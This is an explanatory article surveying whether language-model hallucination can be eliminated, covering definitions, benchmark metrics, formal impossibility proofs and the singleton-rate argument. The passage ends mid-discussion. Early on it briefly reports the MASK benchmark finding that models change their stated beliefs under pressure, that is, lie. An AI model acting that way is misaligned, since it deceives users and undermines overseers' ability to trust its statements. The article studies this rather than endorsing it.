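# Can hallucination in language models be eliminated, or only traded against capability?

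## What counts as a hallucination, and what would eliminating it mean?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as if it were true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said "I don't know" or asked where the letters came from.

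Either of those responses would have been an abstention, which means declining to answer or asking for the missing information. A model that abstained whenever it was about to be wrong would never hallucinate. Researchers disagree about whether developers can build such a model and about what it would lose, whether correct answers, variety in its output or attempts at hard questions.

The word "hallucination" is older than chatbots. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that it first described systems that filled in details with no grounding in their input. Engineers sometimes wanted this and sometimes considered it a fault. Some critics dislike the metaphor because it makes a program sound like a mind, but it is still common, and it now covers so many kinds of failure that a few of them need to be distinguished.

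### Lies, slips of reasoning and unfaithful summaries

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it. To identify a model's belief, the researchers ask it the same question several times in neutral wording and treat a consistent answer as what it believes. They then ask again in a setting that gives the model a reason to answer differently. They count a changed answer as a lie and a false neutral answer as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, more computing power in training correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60). *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) makes the same distinction and describes hallucinations as often being "honest mistakes", though it acknowledges that, with no agreed definition, lies could also be classed as a type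 of hallucination.

Slips of reasoning are harder to separate from hallucinations. In a slip, the model has the facts it needs but combines them incorrectly, as when it gets a multiplication wrong. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such systematic failures from confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the protein variant KRAS G12C, and sometimes named G12D. The model seems to have lacked the fact and guessed. But the distinction is not sharp. Kalai and colleagues analyse miscounted letters within the same framework as invented birthdays, although letter counting is hard for models partly because they process text in chunks called tokens rather than letter by letter. A grader who sees only the final answer usually cannot tell a slip from a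 guess, and tests of factual questions count both as wrong.

A claim can also depart from a document the user has supplied. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates factuality hallucination, which is false about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with the supplied text or the instructions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the input, regardless of whether it is true. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where the document says they took place, *HalluLens* counts the answer "Paris" as a hallucination, although the Games were in Paris. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host after the Paris Games, *HalluLens* counts this as a factual error but not a hallucination, because the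 answer matches the training data.

If a hallucination is a falsehood about the world, both verdicts are reversed. Bang and colleagues say they chose consistency with training data because judging truth requires an outside authority, which people may dispute. But outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, and *HalluLens* has to assume that it includes Wikipedia. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. Truth is the relevant standard for whether models can stop misleading people about the world, because a confident answer that was true two years ago but is now false still misleads them.

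### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text, and for each word the model assigns probabilities to the candidates, given everything before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these word probabilities: p(w₁…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real text more probable, which is equivalent to reducing the average of −log p, called the loss. The loss on a word is about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no sentence in the training text is labeled true or false. The resulting model will complete "She was born on" with a date, whether or not the date was ever in the data.

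Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard recipe. The model first learns to imitate good human-written answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In one example, the question is who is president of South Africa. The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, while the rejected answer says Jacob Zuma. People preferred the true answer in this case, but the reward model predicts what people like, so it is only as good a guide to truth as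 the people doing the comparing.

Verifiable-reward training replaces that learned judge with a program that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. An abstention therefore gets no reward, just like a wrong answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It suits mathematics, where a program can compare the result with a known solution, and tasks where a program can check that instructions were followed. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it as the method of choice for eliciting reasoning, and reports that developers have since extended the idea to tasks where a grader scores answers against a written rubric. The coverage of training is the range of subjects and question types on which answers could be checked and rewarded, and much of the later argument is about what happens outside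 it.

### Calibration

A model can have good reason to doubt an answer it gets wrong, so it matters whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster, an example they take from the statistician Philip Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and the same match holds at every other percentage. If it rains on only 50% of those days, the forecaster is overconfident. Likewise, the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

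Calibration doesn't measure how much a model knows or how often it hallucinates. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, would have no calibration error. A model that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have the largest possible calibration error.

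### Three outcomes and four measures

A model asked a factual question with one correct answer can be right, be wrong, or abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, gives the example of the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. The test also has a partly correct category for answers such as "25", which is accurate but not precise enough.

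On a test of *N* questions, a model gives *c* right answers, *i* wrong answers and *p* partly correct answers, and abstains *a* times. In a hypothetical 100-question test with no partly correct answers, Model A gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 45.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 80% | 50% |
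| Overall error rate | i / N | 15% | 5% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | i / (i + a + p) | 15/20 = 75% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | 65 | 45 |

Model A has the better net score but does worse on both measures of error. It gives 30 more right answers than B and 10 more wrong ones, and the net score lets one right answer make up for one wrong one. If three points were deducted for each error instead of one, both models would score 35, and with any larger penalty B would lead. Whether A is the better model depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who acts on it, which no formula can determine.

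The conditional hallucination rate measures how often a model answers instead of abstaining on the questions it fails to get right. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false. A failed to get 20 questions right and answered 15 of them, so its rate is 75%, but 84% of its 95 answers are right, compared with 91% of B's 55. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a conditional rate of 100%.

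"Hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI and Kalai and colleagues use it for the overall error rate, while Jackson and colleagues use it for the conditional error rate. Model A's hallucination rate is 15% by the first definition and 75% by the second.

A model that abstains on every question gets a perfect score on any measure that counts only errors. Its overall error rate and conditional rate are both zero, but so are its accuracy and net score. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have placed fourth out of 36 on their original test. Models have since improved enough that this matters little in practice, but the measures still put different models first. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, close to the invented model A, while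 Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest conditional rate, 4%. The same tradeoff can appear between successive models from one developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

### Four meanings of "eliminate"

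In the strictest sense, eliminating hallucination means that a model gives no false answer to any possible question, including questions nobody will ever ask. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues that this is impossible. A model fails this standard if it gives even one false answer among infinitely many questions, so we learn little from that failure about how often users will get false answers. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, note that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. Any proof of impossibility must therefore rule that model out, either by requiring real answers or by counting abstention as failure.

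An engineer who talks about eliminating hallucination is more likely to mean that a model almost never gives false answers to the questions people ask. How often it gives them depends on who is asking. The same model may be nearly flawless on capital cities and poor on the birthdays of private citizens. OpenAI grants that some models come near 100% accuracy on simple tests and so eliminate hallucination there. It expects accuracy in real use to stay below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or ask for unavailable information.

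OpenAI nevertheless maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is a different standard, under which a model must give no false answers but may abstain as often as it needs to, even if its accuracy is low. To meet it, the model must be uncertain whenever it is about to be wrong. Even a model that is generally willing to abstain will fail if it is certain of a wrong answer.

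The last meaning also requires that no right answer be lost. Model A would have to abstain on all 15 questions it got wrong and keep all 80 right answers. Calibration alone is not enough for this. Suppose a calibrated model has ten answers, each with 90% confidence. About nine are right and one is wrong, but all ten have the same confidence, so the model can't use it to find the wrong one. Giving all ten produces about one hallucination, while withholding all ten loses about nine right answers to avoid one error. To separate the right answers from the wrong one, the model needs more knowledge or a better sense of what it knows.

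Disputes over whether hallucination can be eliminated often depend on which of these standards the speaker has in mind. The 2024 proof with "inevitable" in its title and OpenAI's article saying "not inevitable" can both be true, because the proof concerns correct answers to every possible question, while OpenAI's claim relies on the model being free to abstain. A falling error rate on everyday questions would not refute either claim.

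### Two opposed views

People who agree on a practical standard still disagree about where training is heading. Some argue that training with verifiable rewards teaches a model to answer confidently, because confident attempts earn reward on checkable tasks. On this view, the model remains overconfident on tasks outside its training, where no checker corrects the habit, however good it becomes at mathematics and code.

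The opposing view is that models hallucinate mainly because they still lack knowledge and reasoning ability. As they improve, they have to guess on fewer questions and so give fewer false answers.

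## Do the impossibility proofs show that hallucination can never be eliminated?

Both views treat hallucination as something that training can increase or reduce, but several groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that no training method can eliminate it. Some of their proofs treat a model as a computer program and construct a set of right answers that the program cannot match. Others treat it as a learner that sees only true statements and has to produce new ones. None of these proofs rules out a model that avoids every false answer by abstaining. Some do show that a model must give something up to avoid all falsehoods, but it is less clear whether users would notice the loss.

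### A truth that contradicts every model

The best-known proof, in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, considers only a language model's inputs and outputs. It defines a model as any program that takes a string of text and eventually returns another, and the truth as a function f that assigns exactly one correct output, f(s), to every possible string s. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f(s) for at least one s.

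The proof uses diagonalization, a technique Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a table with infinitely many rows, one for each model, and infinitely many columns, one for each question. For simplicity, suppose that every answer is a number.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | … |
| Model 2 | 5 | 9 | 2 | … |
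| Model 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| True answer | 5 | 10 | 7 | … |

The bottom row gives the true answers. The true answer to question n is one more than the largest answer that models 1 to n gave. On question 2 the first two models answered 7 and 9, so the true answer is 10. Model 1 is therefore wrong about every question. Model 2 gets question 1 right but is wrong from question 2 onwards, Model 3 is wrong from question 3 onwards, and so on, so every model in the table is wrong about infinitely many questions. Further training doesn't help, because the table has a separate row for each model at each stage of its training.

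This construction works for any list of models that a program could write out. One such list contains every program whose running time grows no faster than some power of the length of its input, and *Hallucination is Inevitable* places all existing language models on it. A program could compute the bottom row by running the models and adding one. But that program has no row in the table, and giving it one would create a new bottom row that differs from it too.

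The rule constructs the true answers so that they disagree with the models' own answers. If a model answers that Paris is the capital of France, the rule can make it wrong by declaring some other city correct. The theorem therefore shows that every model fails under some possible set of right answers, but it doesn't show that every model fails under the actual ones. *Hallucination is Inevitable* tries to close this gap by calling the formal world "a part of the real world", but it doesn't support that claim well enough.

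The case for impossibility is strongest for problems that are hard to compute, where the right answers are fixed in advance. One example is listing every string of n characters that uses only two letters. For n = 100 the list has about 10³⁰ entries, far more than any existing model could print. Another is deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do in every case. Models can't answer all such questions correctly, but they can still avoid saying anything false about them.

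A model cannot avoid hallucination by abstaining under the proof's definition, which treats "I don't know" as just another string, wrong unless f(s) happens to be "I don't know". *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that such an answer differs from the truth without being simply wrong. The original paper concedes much of this in its discussion, where it says that a model may decline any number of questions without hallucinating. It claims that once the model answers a question from outside its training data, some possible truth makes that answer false. The same is true of any prediction that goes beyond the evidence, including the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow.

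*Hallucination is Inevitable* also exempts models that consult a database or other outside source, because they get information about the truth from something other than training examples. But the exemption holds only if the source already contains the table's bottom row. A model with a calculator attached is still a program, so the table can include a row for the pair.

The theorem therefore rules out elimination only in the strictest sense, and only for models that must answer whatever the truth turns out to be. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a broader conclusion from it, describing hallucination as "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability" and saying that developers should aim to reduce and manage it rather than eliminate it. That may be sensible advice, but the theorem is a poor reason for it because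 it doesn't estimate how often users will get a false answer.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it. They allow a question to have several acceptable answers, and they construct a single truth under which every possible model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. (No program can compute this truth, since any program that did would be one of the models and would have to contradict itself.) They then ask how likely a hallucination is. If S is a question drawn at random from those that users ask, and F(S) is the set of acceptable answers to it, the hallucination probability of a model h is

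HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F(S)).

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer, because an infinite set of questions can have a very small probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If a model is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others, users get a wrong answer about once in a million questions, because the probabilities from question 21 onwards add up to 1/2²⁰.

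Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can push HP as close to zero as desired, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. The proof requires that every answer in the training data is acceptable, that the training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the users' questions, and that there are enough of them. To know in advance how much data is enough, the developer also needs a bound on how common long questions are.

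Their proof uses rote memorization. The program stores each question in the training data with its answer, and returns a blank for any other question. Their definition counts the blank as a hallucination unless a blank happens to be acceptable, so the theorem covers abstentions as well as errors. With enough data, even the blanks become rare. In theory, then, a model can correctly answer almost everything people ask, which eliminates hallucination in the practical sense with hardly any right answers lost.

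However, the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid exponential growth if it assumes nothing about language. For any method with too little data, there is some ground truth and some distribution of questions for which its expected hallucination probability is at least one half. They do not conclude that real models need this much data, because real language has regularities that a model can exploit. They left these regularities out to match the assumptions of the theorem they were answering.

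Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations in practice are caused by the data or the algorithm, including its limits on computing time, and not by diagonalization. This seems right, though it gives little reason for optimism. No developer has error-free training data that matches all the questions users will ask, and a program that memorizes every question doesn't show what happens when a model has to generalize. They also acknowledge that the acceptable level of error depends on the application, and compare this to data compression, where engineers routinely ignore sequences of symbols that are improbable enough.

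### Three limits and two ways around them

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) tries to separate the reasons a model might be bound to fail. It treats a model as a program that assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and measures hallucination partly by the total probability the model gives to wrong ones. It describes three limits, due to diagonalization, uncomputability and finite memory.

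Their diagonal argument makes each model's most probable answer to one particular question false. It has the same weaknesses as the earlier version, and it also guarantees only that the model gives this false answer with a probability of at least one divided by the number of possible outputs. If there are a million possible outputs, the guaranteed minimum error rate on that question is one in a million.

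Uncomputability gives a stronger result because it doesn't depend on choosing the correct answers to make the model fail. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a language model could answer this correctly, with more than even probability, for all but a finite number of programs. Someone could store the right answers to the exceptions in a lookup table and ask the model about everything else. The combination would be the program that Turing proved impossible, so every model must fail on infinitely many cases.

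But Shi and colleagues count a refusal as a failure here. A cautious system could run the code for an hour, answer "it stops" if it does, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would never state a falsehood, though it would leave infinitely many questions unanswered. This is consistent with Turing's theorem, which only rules out a system that answers every such question correctly.

The limit of finite memory is the closest to everyday experience. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. A model is a program of finite size, so it can't reproduce a random text whose complexity exceeds the model's. Shi and colleagues give the example of asking for the third paragraph on page 78 of the novel *1984*, word for word. A model that hasn't stored the paragraph can't recite it. It may invent one, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must, since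 it could instead recognize that it doesn't remember.

Making a model larger raises the limit on memory but leaves the other two in place. Shi and colleagues propose two "escape routes". One is an oracle, an outside source that the model consults. They define the true answer to every question as whatever the oracle returns, so a model that copies the oracle is never wrong. The proof is valid but nearly circular, and it does not carry over to a search engine or database, which can be wrong. In their test on invented scientific facts, a model with retrieval reached about 98.6% accuracy. The other route is continual learning, in which the model learns new facts as it encounters them. This extends its memory, but the updated model is still a program of finite size, and Turing's theorem still applies to it.

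They end by recommending that a system faced with a task beyond its abilities should state its limits or ask for a reliable source, which they call "principled abstention". This is good advice, but in their proofs a refusal counts as a failure. Their results, like those of *Hallucination is Inevitable*, concern models that must answer everything, so they don't rule out a model that gives no false answers but sometimes declines to answer.

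### Learning to say only true things

The second family of proofs starts from a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, adapted from work on language learning by Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, and it can stand for the set of all valid statements. The two players, an opponent and a learner, both know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The opponent secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a string that the opponent has not yet shown. Nobody tells the learner whether its string was valid. The learner wins if, after some finite number of steps, everything it produces belongs to K.

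Gold and Angluin had studied a harder task, in which the learner must name K itself, and proved it impossible for most collections of interest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that producing valid strings is possible for every countable collection, meaning every collection whose members fit in a numbered list.

One of their examples shows how a learner can succeed without knowing what K is. Suppose the candidates are all the evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, some with a starting point and some running in both directions. The opponent shows 5 and then 8. K might be 5, 8, 11 and so on, or it might be all the whole numbers. But every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains 11, 14, 17 and so on, so the learner can keep naming these numbers forever without error.

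Other collections are harder, because the candidates that fit the examples may share no strings beyond the examples themselves. If the learner adopts the first candidate on the list that fits, that candidate may contain all of K plus some false strings. In that case, no true example will ever rule it out, and the learner will keep hallucinating.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's solution is to prefer smaller candidates. At each step the learner looks a little further down the list. It keeps a candidate only if that candidate contains every example so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them all. The kept candidates are therefore nested, each inside the one before. Suppose K is the 40th candidate. If any of the first 39 does not contain all of K, the opponent must eventually show a string that candidate lacks, which eliminates it. Once all such candidates are eliminated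 and the learner has looked as far as K, it keeps K permanently, and every later candidate it keeps lies inside K. The learner always takes its next string from the innermost candidate it has kept so far, so from then on all its strings are valid.

In one respect this is a stronger form of elimination than a low error rate, because the learner eventually stops making errors. It also doesn't abstain. But it can choose its subject, which a model answering a user's question can't. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a version in which the opponent supplies a prompt that the learner must complete. A more serious limitation is that the learner may never be able to determine when its errors have stopped. For any finite list of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a sufficient number of examples can be determined in advance. This is also true of some infinite lists, but not all. For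 the evenly spaced sequences, two examples are always enough.

As the learner moves to smaller and smaller candidate languages, it may end up producing valid strings from only a small part of K. Researchers call this mode collapse when it happens in generative models. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a learner could avoid both hallucination and mode collapse, and left the question open.

### Why breadth brings hallucination back

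*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that in most cases a generator cannot have breadth without hallucinating. A generator has breadth if it gives every valid string outside the training data a probability above zero. If it also never hallucinates, the set of strings it can produce must exactly match the unseen part of the target language K.

This fails, for example, when the candidates are "all whole numbers from 0 upwards", "all whole numbers from −1 upwards", "all whole numbers from −2 upwards" and so on, together with "all whole numbers". A cautious learner can win the original game by always naming a number larger than any it has seen, because that number is valid under every candidate. But it will never name a negative number, even if most of them are valid.

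If the learner must also have breadth, the opponent starts by revealing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. K could be the set of numbers from 0 upwards, in which case −1 would be a hallucination, so the learner must eventually stop producing −1. As soon as it stops, the opponent reveals −1 and continues with larger numbers. The learner must now cover everything from −1 upwards and eventually rule out −2. When it does, the opponent reveals −2. If this continues forever, the opponent reveals every whole number, so K was "all whole numbers" from the start, and the learner has repeatedly ruled out valid numbers. If the learner instead reaches a number it never rules out, the opponent never reveals that number, and the learner hallucinates forever.

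Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for every collection in which a learner cannot identify K. They argue that if a generator had both properties, anyone could test whether a string was valid by checking whether the generator could produce it, and could use those tests to work out which candidate was K. Gold and Angluin had shown that no learner can do that. The argument works only if such a check is possible, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that it is for any system that writes one token at a time, which includes today's language models.

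They also find that allowing a generator to miss a finite number of valid strings does not help much, because the same impossibility holds for any generator that eventually stops changing. But a learner that also sees invalid strings, labeled as such, can achieve validity and breadth together for every countable collection. In the example above, a single invalid number is enough. The learner assumes that K is "all whole numbers" until it sees an invalid number, and from then on it assumes that K starts at the smallest valid number it has seen.

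Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training could play this role, since it tells a model which of its outputs are bad. This makes the impossibility look much less permanent. It applies to learning from true examples alone, which resembles pretraining on text without errors, and developers now train models further after pretraining. How much the feedback helps depends on whether it covers the subjects where the model would otherwise make errors.

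### Whether breadth is capability

The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues is relevant to the most demanding practical sense of elimination, in which a model stops stating falsehoods and loses nothing. Whether it shows that a model must become less capable to stop stating falsehoods depends on how closely breadth resembles capability in the ordinary sense.

Breadth covers everything a model could say, while users care about what it answers when they ask. A model that answered every question correctly, but always in the same words, would lack breadth because it could never produce the other correct wordings. A model with perfect breadth could still give an important truth a one-in-a-billion chance. Breadth is also all or nothing, so a generator that omits one valid string fails the test, as does one that omits nearly all of them.

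Still, the loss isn't always trivial. The cautious learner in the example gives up every negative number because it can't tell the valid ones from the invalid ones. Similarly, a model that declines to name an obscure person's birthday avoids a likely error but also gives up the occasional right answer. In such cases, losing breadth does seem to mean losing accuracy, although the theorem doesn't show how much.

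Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei later proposed measuring breadth by degree, as the share of K that the learner produces over the whole game. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), they found a learner that, for any countable collection, produces at least half of K in the long run while making only finitely many errors. No learner can guarantee more than half, because it gets no credit for strings that the opponent reveals first. This measure is more lenient than the one Kalavasis and colleagues use, because it counts everything the learner produces over time and does not require it to be able to produce all of it at once. Even so, the result shows that a learner can stop hallucinating without being limited to a tiny part of K.

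Panigrahi and colleagues then ask what a learner gains if it may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. A rate of zero still allows infinitely many errors if they become rare enough. For example, a learner that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 20 errors in its first million steps, and the share of wrong steps shrinks towards zero. They prove that some collections are impossible for a learner that must eventually stop making errors but possible for one that may keep making them at a rate of zero. They also prove that for every rate above zero, there is a collection that a learner can handle at that rate but at no lower one. For at least one collection, the opponent can prevent the learner from ever producing a valid string.

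This hierarchy exists only for uncountable collections, which are too large to fit in any numbered list. For those collections, it seems to support the idea that some hallucination is unavoidable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem already covers the countable ones, including any collection in which each candidate has a finite description, such as a grammar or a program. Uncountable collections arise when infinitely many facts can each be true or false independently of the others. This describes some parts of the world fairly well, although people will only ever ask about finitely many facts.

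The results also show that a learner cannot always gain breadth by accepting more errors. For any breadth up to one half and any error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which that breadth is the most a learner can guarantee and that rate is the lowest it can guarantee. Allowing a higher error rate, even 100%, does not increase the breadth. In the earlier example, however, a learner could cover more of the truth by tolerating falsehoods. Whether hallucination and breadth trade against each other therefore depends on the collection, and no theorem establishes how much breadth, if any, a real model would gain by hallucinating more.

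### Saying anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach the most pessimistic conclusion with the simplest argument. They imagine a finite set of possible statements, a few true and the rest false. A model trains on a sample of the true ones and then produces its own statements without a prompt. Its innovation rate is the probability that it produces a statement not in its training data. Since the training data contains only true statements, the model can hallucinate only when it innovates.

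The proof of the converse uses two assumptions. The first is that at most K statements are true, where K is now a number rather than a language and is small compared with |U|, the number of statements the model has not seen. The second is that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. At most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, so each has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. With 1,000 truths and a million unseen statements, that chance is at most 0.1%. In that case, a model that innovates at all will have a nonzero hallucination rate with a probability of at least 99.9%. Its expected hallucination rate is at least 99.9% of its innovation rate, so a model that says something new 10% of the time will hallucinate at least 9.99% of the time on average.

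Under these assumptions, the only sure way for a model to avoid hallucination is never to say anything that was not in its training data. The theorem rules out a model that produces new true statements but no false ones. More training text does not help as long as the model still makes statements that were not in the data and false statements still far outnumber true ones. A model can still abstain, because it can repeat "I don't know" if that sentence was in the data.

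The proof depends on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which means the model can learn nothing from its data about which new statements to trust. But someone who has learned to add can work out that 347 + 589 is 936 rather than 937 without having seen that sum before. Similarly, a model that has read that Paris is the capital of France can say so in a new sentence. Both examples count as innovation, and the assumption is false in both. Das and Srivastava note that their framework does not account for meaning, and that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

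They also tested the idea on small models that predict each word from the few words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Innovation and hallucination rates rose and fell together across the models. But the judges, one human and four language models, decided only whether each new text could pass as a review, not whether it was true, and models this simple can't reason from one fact to another. The test shows that crude models produce nonsense when they go beyond their training data, but it is weak evidence that better models must do the same. The theorem fits best where no pattern connects one fact to the next, as with strangers' birthdays, and worst in subjects such as arithmetic, where a few examples can reveal a rule that settles all the other cases.

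## Why does training on true text still produce false statements?

Some hallucinations repeat misconceptions in the training text. But *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that, under certain conditions, even a model trained only on true statements must produce false ones, at a rate close to the share of its training facts that appear exactly once. Strangers' birthdays are the standard example of such facts. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions, abstentions and other kinds of error. Both proofs concern models fresh from pretraining, and neither implies that a finished assistant must hallucinate.

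### Good predictions that make false statements

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well must give them a fair amount of probability. This helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model writes such sentences itself, nearly all of them will be false, because its training data doesn't include what most people had for lunch. The model could avoid writing them only by giving this common type of sentence too little probability, which would make it worse at prediction.

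A model that composed entire sentences at once would still produce false statements if it fitted the same text, because the probabilities for whole texts determine the probabilities for each next word, and vice versa. OpenAI rejects the explanation that the problem comes from writing word by word, in which a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date.

### How a text generator doubles as a classifier

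Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. They start with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, which are texts that contain at least one falsehood. |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that gives no probability to anything in E. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text drawn from p̂ is in E.

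Any such model can also serve as a classifier. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, draws a text from p if it lands heads, and picks a text at random from E if it lands tails. The classifier looks up the probability that the model gives to this text. It answers "valid" if the probability is above 1/|E| and "invalid" otherwise. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv (short for "is it valid"), is the share of texts it labels wrongly. Theorem 1 states that

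err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures a kind of calibration. Let T be the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model writes a text from T and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof covers the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. The first is accepting a false text. Each false text has a 1/(2|E|) chance of coming up in the test, so accepting it adds that much to err_iiv. But the classifier accepts it only if the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, so the same text adds at least twice as much to err.

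The second mistake is to reject a true text. Suppose the rejected true texts make up 30% of the training distribution. They come up in 15% of tests, because the coin lands heads only half the time. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. There are at most |V| true texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the 30% is false, so 15 percentage points of classification error lead to nearly 30 points of false output.

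A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 possible claims about one person's birthday, and the model, which has never seen the correct one, gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, which makes err_iiv one half. T is empty, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is very slightly higher.

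The theorem is useful because it shows that the causes of misclassification, which statisticians have studied for decades, also cause false statements. But it doesn't give the value of err_iiv for any real model. It also guarantees nothing unless false texts outnumber true ones, because otherwise |V|/|E| is at least 1 and cancels the rest of the bound.

### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the training data alone is enough to estimate the classification error. Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, Turing's method estimates a 5% chance (50/1,000) that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. This is because each of the 1,000 butterflies was equally likely to have been caught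 last, and only those 50 would have been a new species at that point. Statisticians call the probability of drawing something absent from the sample the "missing mass".

The singleton rate, sr, applies this estimate to training data. It is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, leaving out abstentions. Because the rate counts examples rather than distinct facts, a data set that gives Ann's birthday four times and Bob's once has a singleton rate of 20%, not 50%.

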